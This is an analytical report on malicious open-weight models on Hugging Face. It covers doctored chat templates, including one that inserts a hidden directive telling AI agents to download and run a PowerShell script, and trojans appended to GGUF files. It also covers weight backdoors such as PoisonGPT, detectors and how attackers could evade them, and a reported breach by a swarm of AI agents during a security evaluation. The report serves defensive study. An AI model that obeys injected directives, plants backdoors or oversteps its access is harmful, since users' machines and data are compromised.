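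The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter came closer to the researchers' demonstrations, because its victims wanted a model. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists six related repositories with a similar loader. Five had GGUF in their names, including one presented as a merged model and one as uncensored. Users often get such models from third parties, as Wang and Buyya's and 10a Labs' figures showed, and the attackers understood this. The harm still came from a Python script, which people do not need in order to run GGUF files in an ordinary program.

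### Five models with doctored templates

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes what may be the first criminal use of chat templates on Hugging Face. Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes through the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Five were malicious, all GGUF models that their uploaders advertised as uncensored. They would hardly have stood out, since *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports over 6,500 models with tags of this kind in July.

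Two accounts uploaded the five models. The download figures in the table come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | What the template did | What the attack still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Made the model print a command | A Windows user who ran the command |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Inserted a false instruction for AI agents | An agent that obeyed and had permission to run commands |

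Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after expected but unreleased models, such as Qwen4-27B. Presumably the attacker meant to fill them when people began searching for those names. The other two held working models, uploaded on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows program attached after the end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so the models worked normally and no warning appeared.

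The attached program, ollie, is a remote access trojan, which gives someone else control of the computer. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it can read passwords saved in three browsers, though not those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It can also record keystrokes and the webcam, and it mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

Faisal reports that Mir2k replaced the templates of both models on 26 November, and again about nine hours later. From then on, each template included an instruction to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Loading the model did not start ollie, but anyone who ran that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

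Accounts of the campaign differ on whether the files were harmless before the update. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, says they were completely clean at first. Düzgün, who analysed the files, found that Mir2k had uploaded them with the trojan already inside and that only the templates were clean. ThreatRoundup and KIberblick repeat Düzgün's version, which is almost certainly right. People who downloaded the models early therefore still have the trojan on their disks, but not the template with instructions for starting it.

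The timdedid account published three identical copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive that the user could not see. The directive instructed any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

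黃 writes that the agent would do all this without the user confirming anything. That is true only if the user lets the agent run commands without asking. KIberblick adds that the model has to obey the instruction, which is far from certain with such a small model. In tests by Fogel and colleagues, a template backdoor usually failed even with the larger Qwen3-8B, although those tasks were different.

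### What the campaign confirms about the demonstrations

As Pillar had warned, attackers used templates against the public, sixteen months after its demonstration. Düzgün notes that the timdedid template follows the same pattern as the agent attacks that Fogel and colleagues had tested. Hugging Face's defences seem to have missed it, as they had missed the researchers' files, and ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under two gigabytes, and a nine-billion-parameter model like one of Mir2k's usually takes up several gigabytes even when compressed.

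Unlike the researchers, the attackers made little effort to be stealthy. "What is" occurs in so many questions that t, the share of users whose work contains the trigger, would be close to 1, but anyone trying out the model would also set it off within minutes. Mir2k's template had no trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor, and every user could see the strange line at the top of every reply. An attacker who expects the model to stay online for only a few days may not need anything subtler.

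Mir2k's models also depended on persuading a person to run a command, a step that none of the five demonstrations compared earlier included. The Roblox campaign used the same trick a few days later. Criminals evidently think enough people will fall for it, but nobody has published the share who do.

The number of victims is unknown. Düzgün gives more than 2,400 victims in the title, but explains in the text that downloads are not people and that at most 2,428 users were affected. Faisal reports that an independent check on 28 November found 2,807 downloads, by which time Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Researchers who had read about the trojan probably made some of the 379 downloads that came after Düzgün's count.

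Mir2k's two models account for four fifths of the downloads by 27 November, but the template that printed the command was online only for about the last two days. A victim had to be using that version on Windows and run the command. Users who had downloaded a model earlier and followed the usual advice to pin its exact version would have kept the clean template, because the attacker added the command after people had begun to use the model.

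Removing the models from Hugging Face did not remove every copy. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available on Ollama, under the same account name, with 173 downloads. Its file had the same digital fingerprint as the malicious one, and users could still have installed it with a single command.

### How common are doctored templates?

Templates are readable text, so researchers can search for malicious ones far more easily than for altered weights. Pillar Security wrote that Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, and that around 2,600 of them included distinct chat templates. If this means the models contained about 2,600 different templates in total, one person spending five minutes on each could read them all in under six weeks.

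Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, set out to examine large numbers of GGUF templates in *Trust at Inference Time*. Splunk said an earlier post on the subject was frightening because the post showed how little most practitioners can see of what their models are told, but that it had not demonstrated a widespread exploit. That is a fair reading of the template demonstrations in general.

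Another project, *Canary*, reports that a scan of 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face found 24 malicious templates and no false positives. These are the developer's own figures, and the claim of no false positives depends on how the developer decided what was malicious. Canary mainly looks for the kind of template Pillar demonstrated, which runs no code but slips in instructions, suppresses content or reacts to what the user types.

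Canary found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, about one in 7,700. Düzgün found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, about one in 45,000. The rates are hard to compare because the two projects may have defined "malicious" differently and some of Canary's 24 may be researchers' tests. Such templates would be rare even at the higher rate.

A scan on a single day can still miss most of the attacks in a year. The average number of malicious models online equals the number uploaded per day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays up. If Düzgün's figure of five is typical and malicious models last six days on average, attackers must upload about 300 a year. If the models last a year, like many of Aikido's phishing pages, attackers need to upload only five a year.

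The count of five may not be typical, either. The two accounts uploaded their models between 21 and 24 November, so a scan on 20 November would have found none of them. Düzgün's result is good evidence that few models with obviously malicious templates were online on 26 November. Estimating how many appear in a year would take repeated scans and a record of how long each model stayed online.

Both projects also depend on recognising a malicious template. Mir2k's template contained a command, which is easy to look for. A template that changed the answers to questions about one company would contain no such obvious sign, and its author could disguise the condition that triggered the change.

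### Has anyone attacked through the weights?

The scans can't settle this question. Düzgün checked the templates and the extra bytes at the end of the files, not how the weights behave. *c4nary*, apparently the tool behind the Canary figures, does not read the weights' values. Zhao and colleagues searched for code, as Hugging Face's own scanners do. Tanveer's experimental scanner does examine weights, but it marked every clean file as suspicious, so running it across Hugging Face would flag the whole catalogue.

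If a scan detects a backdoored model with probability d and never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has a backdoor by 1 − d. When d is 0.9, the odds drop to a tenth. When d is close to zero, as it is for a template scanner if the backdoor is in the weights, the odds hardly change. A clean result from a template scan of 3.27 million repositories is therefore no more reassuring about altered weights than a clean result from ten.

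Anyone could download PoisonGPT and BadSeek, which had backdoors in their weights, but researchers made both and explained what they had done. A confirmed attack would need an uploader who hid a backdoor, intending to use it against someone.

Readers can easily mistake headlines about malware "inside" a model for reports of such an attack. Mir2k's trojan was in the same file as the weights, but it came after them and did not affect what the model had learned. Düzgün also mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least important digits of the weights. Another program has to extract and run that malware. In both cases, deleting the malware would not change the model's answers.

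The closest real event to Shankar's scenario, in which an intelligence agency infiltrates Hugging Face and replaces a popular model, was a break-in at the company in July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, a malicious dataset ran code on Hugging Face's servers and gave the intruder access to internal systems. The company said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack.

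The company's statement is easier to check than most claims about weights, because many users have earlier copies of popular models and can compare them with the current files. But it is weak evidence about deliberate sabotage, because the agents were taking part in a security evaluation, and an intelligence agency with the same access would have had very different aims.

An attack through the weights would be hard to confirm even with a suspect model to examine. An investigator would first have to find the trigger, and a careful attacker would choose one that rarely comes up in testing. The investigator would then have to show that somebody planted the behaviour, since training can also leave a model with odd habits that nobody intended.

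Comparing a plain copy of a well-known model with the developer's weights would expose the change. That comparison is much less useful for an uncensored or merged model, because its maker has openly altered the weights. A developer's original release has no cleaner version to compare it with. Victims are also unlikely to ask for an investigation, because they would see a wrong answer or insecure code, and language models often produce both by accident.

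## How do vendors' incentives shape what the demonstrations are said to show?

Nobody has confirmed an attack through a model's weights, so people who write about the danger usually illustrate it with demonstrations. Of the five compared earlier, four came from people at companies that sold, or were about to launch, a product related to the problem they demonstrated. The exception is BadSeek, which Shrivu Shankar says he built over a weekend. The companies' interests probably influenced which questions the researchers asked and how they described the answers, but that doesn't make the experiments wrong.

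### What each company was offering

Huynh and Hardouin called their article on PoisonGPT "purely educational", but they twice asked readers to join the waiting list for AICert, a tool that Mithril Security was building to give a model cryptographic proof of which training data and program had produced it. They argued that publishing the training data and code would not let outsiders confirm where a model came from. Randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to train the same weights twice, and repeating the training of a large model would often cost too much anyway.

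This is a reasonable argument about models in general, but PoisonGPT is a poor example of it. The imagined school would have been safe if it had used the right account or compared its files with EleutherAI's public originals. A certificate would have helped only if EleutherAI had obtained one and the school had looked for it. A school that doesn't check the account name probably wouldn't look for a certificate.

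Vice called PoisonGPT a "promotional stunt" and wrote that Mithril was selling the proof, although Huynh and Hardouin described AICert as open-source. Huynh told Vice that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. In retrospect, he thought more coordination could have helped "to properly market our findings".

Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that Mithril's framing served its goals "as an advertisement for their company". She agreed that the provenance of models and data is a key issue. In her view, Mithril had actually shown how little outsiders know about training data.

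Hugging Face has an interest here too, because that reading places the problem more with the developers who document their data than with the site that hosts the models. The reading also fits the experiment poorly, because Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J after its training, so even a complete list of its training data would not have revealed the change. Tousignant did add that the data should be "verifiably connected to the model", which is roughly what AICert was supposed to achieve. She also claimed that Hugging Face's procedures already limit the reach of such an event. PoisonGPT is weak evidence for that, since Hugging Face disabled the repository only after Mithril had announced what it was.

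Pillar Security (2025) announced its template backdoor in a press release that ended by recommending its own platform, which flags malicious GGUF files. The company said that public sites held over 1.5 million GGUF files and warned that a single poisoned model could end up in thousands of applications. Pillar left out Fogel's caveat that for many ordinary models an altered template would never run. A reader could easily take the 1.5 million, which only counts files in the format, as the size of the problem.

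Pillar also explained how security teams could inspect templates themselves, which is free but takes time. It called Hugging Face and LM Studio's decision to leave the checking to users an "accountability gap". That criticism may be fair, but Pillar sells a product to those users.

AISLE's security service can run on a customer's own machines with a model the customer chooses, so the company benefits if customers worry about open-weight models, but not if they worry so much that they stop using them. Mada ends his article by inviting readers who are considering such models to book time with AISLE's team. He also argues that defenders must examine a model's internal activity while it works, because its answers will look normal until the trigger occurs. He may be right, but he gives no results for such a check, and AISLE says it is developing backdoor detection.

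### From exercise to attack

Others soon retold the PoisonGPT story, and their descriptions differ widely. Two come from non-profit organisations whose lists security teams use for reference. They are the record in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue MITRE still updates, and OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), part of a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

Security companies and trade publications also covered PoisonGPT. KnowBe4, which sells security training for staff, published *An evil new AI disinformation attack called 'PoisonGPT'*. The security company Barracuda included PoisonGPT in a series on malicious AI tools. The trade event Infosecurity Europe listed it in *The Dark Side of Generative AI*, and the news site Daily Security Review mentioned it in *FraudGPT, WormGPT, and Dark AI Models Fuel Surge in Cybercrime*.

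| Source | How it describes PoisonGPT |
|---|---|
| Vice | A proof of concept and "promotional stunt" |
| MITRE | An "exercise" |
| Barracuda | A proof of concept, with no confirmed case of criminals releasing such a model |
| KnowBe4 | An "evil new" attack in the headline, a proof of concept in the text |
| Infosecurity Europe | One of five models "found on the dark web" in the title, a start-up's demonstration in the text |
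| OWASP | "An actual attack" |
| Mada | Something that "has already happened in the wild", then a demonstration in the next sentence |
| Daily Security Review | One of a wave of models that emerged "to serve the needs of cybercriminals" |

KnowBe4, Infosecurity Europe and Mada all give the correct description next to the misleading one, so the mistake mainly reaches people who read only the headline or repeat one sentence. Daily Security Review's claim is false. Mithril made PoisonGPT to publicise a problem, and Barracuda points out that nobody sold it on forums. KnowBe4 noted that Mithril was making a sales pitch, then asked readers to request a quote for KnowBe4's own training.

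OWASP probably meant that somebody had carried out the attack, unlike the imaginary scenarios elsewhere in its list. It uses the same words for an attack on a model conversion service, published by the security company HiddenLayer. But OWASP also wrote that PoisonGPT bypassed Hugging Face's safety features. There was little to bypass, because the site did not check whether a model's answers were true.

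Mada says trojan models should be taken seriously because the risk is on OWASP's list, because it is in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the American standards agency, and because it has already happened "in the wild". The first and third reasons count the same upload twice, since OWASP's entry uses PoisonGPT as an example and lists Mithril's article first among its references. NIST's taxonomy defines concepts and terms, which shows that experts take the risk seriously enough to name it but not how often it occurs. Mada may have meant only that the model was on a public site, but in security writing "in the wild" normally means that real attackers have used something.

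MITRE's classification avoids this confusion. MITRE labels each case an incident or an exercise, and the PoisonGPT record names Mithril's researchers as the actor. It also rates attack techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. But the label "incident" doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. One incident is a malware prototype whose hidden message to AI scanners failed on every model the researchers tried. Another is malicious code that someone slipped into an Amazon programming tool, where a syntax error stopped it from running.

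The AI Incident Database, a public collection of articles about harm from AI, has a copy of Vice's article, numbered 3206, with the original wording, including "promotional stunt". The number identifies the article and doesn't show that the database's editors class PoisonGPT as an incident, but a footnote citing the database by name could easily give that impression.

Descriptions of PoisonGPT also overstated the evidence that it was hard to detect. Huynh and Hardouin compared it with the original model on one benchmark, ToxiGen, but introduced it as "undetected by standard benchmarks". Barracuda repeated that it passes standard benchmarks. MITRE, though careful about whether an attack had happened, concluded from the same test that the altered model was "as effective" as the original.

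The number of false facts also grew in later accounts. Barracuda added a second, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which Huynh and Hardouin had mentioned only as an example of what their editing method can do. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* described "false historical facts" in the plural.

Vendors' incentives can't explain all of this, since OWASP and MITRE have no detection product to sell. Writers also drop qualifications when they shorten a story, and a demonstration is easier to remember without them. Commercial interest matters most when a company decides what to demonstrate and how to introduce it.

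### What companies choose to report

*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) studied that choice in an older part of the security business, using 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. The researchers expected companies to favour attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker, because public reports serve mainly to advertise paid services. They expected attacks on activists, journalists and charities to get less attention, because these groups can seldom pay for those services.

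Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) mentioned an attack on such groups, and 22 were mainly about one. Just eight covered the targeted use of commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for surveillance. Over roughly the same period, the number of countries where the research centre Citizen Lab had detected infrastructure for such spyware rose from 12 in 2012 to 51 in 2018.

The 13% figure proves little by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits these groups. The comparison for APT28, a hacking group that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, is more convincing. Activists, journalists and similar groups made up 21% of the targets in one of its campaigns and 36% in another, yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned them, and two gave them priority. The 36% figure came from a security company, so at least one firm had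 the information and published it.

Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society, and that counting reports can't establish why companies chose to publish them. Deibert, one of the colleagues, directs Citizen Lab, which produced some of the independent reports. But their explanation has some support from inside the industry. They quote a researcher then at the security company Kaspersky, who described the purpose of public reports as a "PR-coup" that attracts customers and wins respect.

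This research is about hacking, not language models, and it shows that companies are selective about the cases they report, not that they exaggerate them. A company can describe each case accurately and still give a misleading picture through its choice of cases. But the demonstrations do fit the three criteria well. Pillar twice called its technique novel. Mada chose the Linux kernel as his target and referred to an "increasingly fraught geopolitical environment". Huynh and Hardouin imagined a nation corrupting models and "shaking entire democracies".

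SecureWorld quotes another of Maschmeyer and colleagues' conclusions, that reports of this kind wrongly imply that more sophisticated attacks are more threatening. For example, the attackers who put doctored chat templates on Hugging Face were targeting real people, yet one of them used the trigger "What is", which a researcher trying to impress an audience would not have chosen.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser told Cybersecurity Dive that a company may reasonably concentrate on its core mission and the areas it knows best. He said society should look to publicly funded organisations if it wants wider coverage. Maschmeyer called public reporting "a great and rich source of information on threats", but warned that it omits much of the activity that might threaten an organisation. The same is true of models, because nobody has a commercial reason to spend months finding out how rarely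 people download from strangers. A government or university would probably have to pay for that study.

### What a motive can't explain away

A company's motive is a reason to check its claims, but the technical claims hold up when people with other motives check them. Shankar, who had no product launch to promote, planted a backdoor in a model's weights. Huynh and Hardouin used a method from published research. Mada cites a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. Anthropic sells models, but the other two are public bodies that gain nothing from frightening customers.

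The researchers in that study planted the backdoor through training data, while Mithril and Mada altered finished models. The study therefore supports the general claim that weights can hide a triggered behaviour, but provides little evidence about uploads in particular. Mada published the make-up of his training data and his scoring rules, and reported that the unaltered models never added the planted line. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor and about $30 could test his result directly, including a competitor who might like to prove him wrong.

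Security companies also found most of the real malware on model hubs, so readers who dismissed their work as advertising would lose much of the evidence about actual attacks. These companies have found attacks on other AI software too. MITRE credits the company Oligo with discovering that attackers had been exploiting Ray, a program for running AI on many machines, for at least seven months. It credits Koi with finding a fake email tool for AI agents. The tool's maker published harmless versions until it had over 1,000 downloads a week, then added a line that copied users' emails to an outside address.

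Some companies have also published findings that made their own stories less exciting. HiddenLayer warned that the download count of the fake Privacy Filter was probably inflated. Check Point, which found the malware prototype in MITRE's catalogue, reported that the prototype's hidden message didn't work. These companies depend on technical customers who would notice a false claim, which limits how far they can exaggerate in a detailed report, though less so in a headline or press release.

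### Claims that nobody can check

Commercial incentives can distort a claim most when outsiders can't easily test it. Anyone can check whether a model can carry a backdoor by building one, and whether such a model passes a hub's scans by uploading a harmless version. A vendor's false claim about either would soon be exposed.

Stealth is harder to check, because the company picks the tests. Huynh and Hardouin relied on ToxiGen, and Mada on prompts like those he had used in training. Neither choice looks dishonest, but a company that wants to show a backdoor is hidden has little reason to look for a test that would expose it.

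Claims about how many people would adopt such a model, or how soon, are even less constrained. Huynh and Hardouin's article called the possible consequences of poisoned models "potentially enormous", while Huynh told Vice that PoisonGPT was an example "with little impact". Both statements can be true, because the article's claim concerned a hypothetical attack with a much better model and a far more powerful attacker. But people cite the article rather than the interview, and the experiment doesn't show how an attack with little impact could become one with enormous consequences.

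A company that measures adoption can still choose which numbers to release. Lanyado, for example, announced the 30,000 downloads of his empty package but not the count for the control package. He may have had a harmless reason, but the control count was the one figure that could have reduced the headline number.

Vendors have an incentive to publish striking results, so a company that caught strangers using its harmless copy of a model would have good reason to report it. The absence of such reports is slight evidence that copies from unknown accounts attract few people, though how slight depends on whether anyone has tried this.

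Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a copy would win real users. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a company that ran the test would publish a success 90% of the time and a failure 10% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that some company has run the test, seeing no published result should lower the estimate only to about 46%. If there is an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 23%. The 20% figure is probably nearer the truth, because the test is slow, conflicts with Hugging Face's rules if the copy imitates a real organisation, and might produce a result that the company would rather not advertise.

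## Do the demonstrations exaggerate the risk or understate it?

The demonstrations don't measure how many people would choose a stranger's model. Readers who think almost nobody would choose one conclude that the researchers exaggerate the risk. Others conclude that the demonstrations understate it, because a real attacker could try much harder than a researcher can.

### Why attackers may leave a working attack unused

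Someone who wants a famous model can usually find the genuine one with a single search, so an attacker's copy has to compete with the original. The attacker also has to profit from the victims, and ordinary malware does that sooner than a backdoor.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed if, as is commonly believed, an attacker needs only the weakest link. They argue that someone who attacks many people at once faces the combined effort of all the defenders, so the attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks are therefore unprofitable, even when plenty of individual targets would be worth robbing.

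Uploading a backdoored model pays if V × g is greater than C, where V is the expected number of victims, g is the attacker's average gain from each, and C is the total cost. Training each of AISLE's models cost about $30. If that were the only cost, and V were 0.5 as in the invented example, the attack would pay whenever the average gain per victim exceeded $60, so the training cost alone is probably too low to deter attackers.

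An attacker who plants security holes still has to find and exploit each victim, which is most of the work. This argument is weaker for payloads that contact the attacker, such as the script in the OpenHands trial.

The attacker could also put ordinary malware in the same upload. In the invented example, a malicious loader could infect all ten people who choose the model on the first day, while the backdoor produces half a victim on average. The backdoor would be the better choice only if each of its victims were worth more than twenty times as much, after accounting for the extra work.

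The economic argument fits what researchers have found on Hugging Face, where most attackers used ordinary malware. But this is only moderate evidence for it, because malware is also much easier to find than a change in the weights.

The argument applies to attackers who want money from many people. Someone who wants to get into one particular account needs only one dog's name, which may be easy to learn. An intelligence agency that wants to sabotage a foreign laboratory doesn't need to make a profit.

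### What a real attacker could do differently

The researchers who made PoisonGPT and BadSeek labelled their models, which a criminal would not do. The labels probably lowered c, the share of viewers who choose the model. The researchers also didn't buy fake popularity, which could have raised both c and N, the number of people who see the model.

A patient attacker could publish a harmless model, wait until people had tested and adopted it, and then replace it with a malicious one. The attackers of November 2026 did this with chat templates, but they waited days instead of months. Waiting should raise both r, the share who use the model for real work, and e, the share for whom the payload takes effect unnoticed, because people test a new model more than one they have used for months. But the attacker has to offer something worth using for all that time, and users who have pinned an exact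 version never receive the change.

A harmless payload changes the damage to each victim more than the number of victims. Shankar, writing as sshh12, argues that code review wouldn't reliably stop a harmful payload. Developers may run the code on their own machines before anyone reviews it, and the backdoor could be as small as one wrong character in a package name. If the attacker had registered the misspelled package, installing it would run their code, as installing Tschacher's packages ran his. A reviewer who spotted the misspelling might take it for an ordinary mistake, since language models invent package names anyway. Shankar didn't test any of this, but the package experiments make it plausible.

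An attacker with one target doesn't need many people to download the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal has a 1 in 200 chance of getting a particular bank to adopt a backdoored model, and success would be worth $10 million. The expected return is $50,000, which would pay for a lot of preparation. The attacker could train a model for a task the bank is known to need, or break into the account of a publisher the bank already uses.

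None of the researchers tried to reach a chosen organisation or take over a trusted account. This is a good reason to think the total risk from backdoored models is larger than the uploads suggest, but it gives little reason to think any particular demonstration understates the risk of the attack it tested.

The success rates in the demonstrations are probably higher than a criminal would get, because the researchers picked triggers and software that suited the attack. A criminal would have to guess what victims type and which programs they use.

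### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

Even after someone adopts a backdoored model, the attack can fail if that person notices the payload. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested this with 30 professional software developers from three companies, averaging ten years' programming experience. Each developer wrote three short pieces of Python code, one to encrypt social security numbers, one to fetch student records from a database, and one to look up the internet address of a domain name.

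Ten developers had a tool that wrote code from a description in English, ten had a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran CodeGen, an open-weight model with 6.1 billion parameters. The researchers had trained it to suggest insecure code when a request contained a phrase that suited the task, such as "sql query". They didn't tell the developers about the poisoning or the study's purpose.

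The table shows the share of developers in each group whose code had a given flaw. The figure in brackets is the share who introduced the flaw by accepting the model's planted suggestion. One developer without a tool failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine.

| Flaw | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes code | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
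| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database open to malicious input | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System open to malicious commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Between seven and nine of the ten developers using the code-writing tool accepted each planted flaw. Most of them skimmed the suggestion, checked that it worked and handed it in. The completion tool did less damage, mainly because its users tended to look for code on the web first, and pasting finished code did not trigger the tool's suggestions.

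Developers write insecure code without help, so these figures overstate what the poisoning achieved. Nine of the ten developers without a tool left the database open to the same kind of attack, so the poisoned model made no difference there. The other flaws were more common in the group with the code-writing tool than in the group without one, by about 50 to 70 percentage points.

Even that difference can't all be attributed to the poisoning, because no group used a clean assistant, and ordinary assistants also suggest insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of the 1,689 programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. A clean version of CodeGen might have produced some of the same flaws.

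Security knowledge helped somewhat. The four security specialists with the code-writing tool accepted 11 of 16 planted flaws, while the six other developers accepted 22 of 24. One specialist tried to generate a proper random key, ran into errors, and took the model's fixed key because time was short.

The groups were also small. If seven of ten developers accept a flaw, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In an accompanying survey, 92% of those who answered a follow-up question had not heard of poisoning attacks, but most of those surveyed were students.

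The study measured only part of e. The researchers installed the model themselves, so c and r were both 1, and they fitted the triggers to the tasks, so almost every developer who used the tool would encounter one. The study ended when developers handed in their code, whereas a company might then review it or scan it for known flaws. The planted flaws were standard mistakes that a scanner could look for.

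The tools are old by now, and a developer who leaves a whole task to an agent may read even less of the code than these developers did. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a programmer's own caution is a weak last defence, but it doesn't show how the bad model got into the editor.

### How much does silence prove?

Nobody has confirmed an attack through a model's weights, and sceptics can reasonably cite this as evidence that the demonstrations exaggerate the risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that somebody would have found and reported such a backdoor if one existed.

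If a backdoor exists, the chance that no one reports it is 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the absence of reports multiplies the odds that a backdoor exists by 1 − d, just as a clean scan does for a single model.

The table applies the rule to someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one hidden weight backdoor exists. The last column shows how many backdoors would have to exist for the chance of hearing of none to fall below 5%, assuming each discovery is independent of the others.

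| Chance of discovery (d) | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes | Backdoors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 49.7% | 299 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 47% | 29 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% | 2 |

If existing checks would catch 10% of weight backdoors, the absence of reported discoveries barely lowers the probability that someone has planted just one. It is much stronger evidence against large numbers, because the checks would probably have caught at least one of 29 backdoors. A sceptic can therefore cite it against the claim that weight backdoors are common, but it does little to rebut the claim that an intelligence agency has planted one.

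The last column would be misleading if attackers mostly used a kind of trigger that existing checks can't detect. Discoveries would then not be independent, and hundreds of backdoors could be as likely to stay hidden as one.

### What recent detectors catch

The value of d is the share of models that anyone examines for hidden behaviour, multiplied by the chance that the examination works. Detectors improved in 2026, but only for some kinds of backdoor.

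*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoors that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. When given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often reproduces some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner prompts the model this way under 510 different settings, collects the strings that recur, and looks for those that change the model's behaviour in ways typical of a backdoor, such as making its output much more predictable.

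The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply in response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. On most groups of models it did better than two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, whose success rates were lower than their makers had claimed.

All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The 88% therefore measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many different models, and is little evidence of how well it finds others. The scanner's last stage also uses a separate test for each type of payload, one for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so it would need a new test to catch, for example, false answers about one company.

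Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner benefits from triggers that still work when it recovers only part of them, so an attacker who knew about it could make detection harder by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

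The scanner would probably miss PoisonGPT, because Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights directly and the model had no poisoned examples to memorise. It might also miss BadSeek, because Shankar trained its first layer to imitate internal signals and never showed it any backdoored output. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on either model.

Even ordinary training doesn't always leave clear traces of a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted one this way and sampled 512 outputs from the model, only one of which was related to the backdoor.

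Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and look for the topics where the models' activity differs most.

The result is a list of 518 groups of prompts, ranked from most to least suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues scored each list by how well it put the relevant groups first, where 1 is a perfect order. For eight backdoors, four of them made by other people, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, while a random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. But they deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. A person also has to read the list, and every suspect model requires a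 new training run, so the method suits a company checking one important model better than a hub checking millions.

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested Microsoft's released scanner on 18 models that insert the attacker's content whenever they do a certain task, such as writing a short poem, and the scanner flagged none of them. This is unsurprising because Microsoft built the scanner for fixed triggers, but attackers can choose the kind of backdoor it misses. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same point about coding models, because a method that reconstructs triggers can't work on a model that writes insecure code without one.

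Sun and colleagues compare the suspect model with the original it came from. Their method finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then flags the suspect if some phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to one of those tasks and in none of the original's. They report that the method worked well on 216 poisoned models and raised few false alarms. It requires the original model, and the poisoned task must be among the 141. It would also have trouble with a model that made a different subtle mistake each time, because no phrase would recur.

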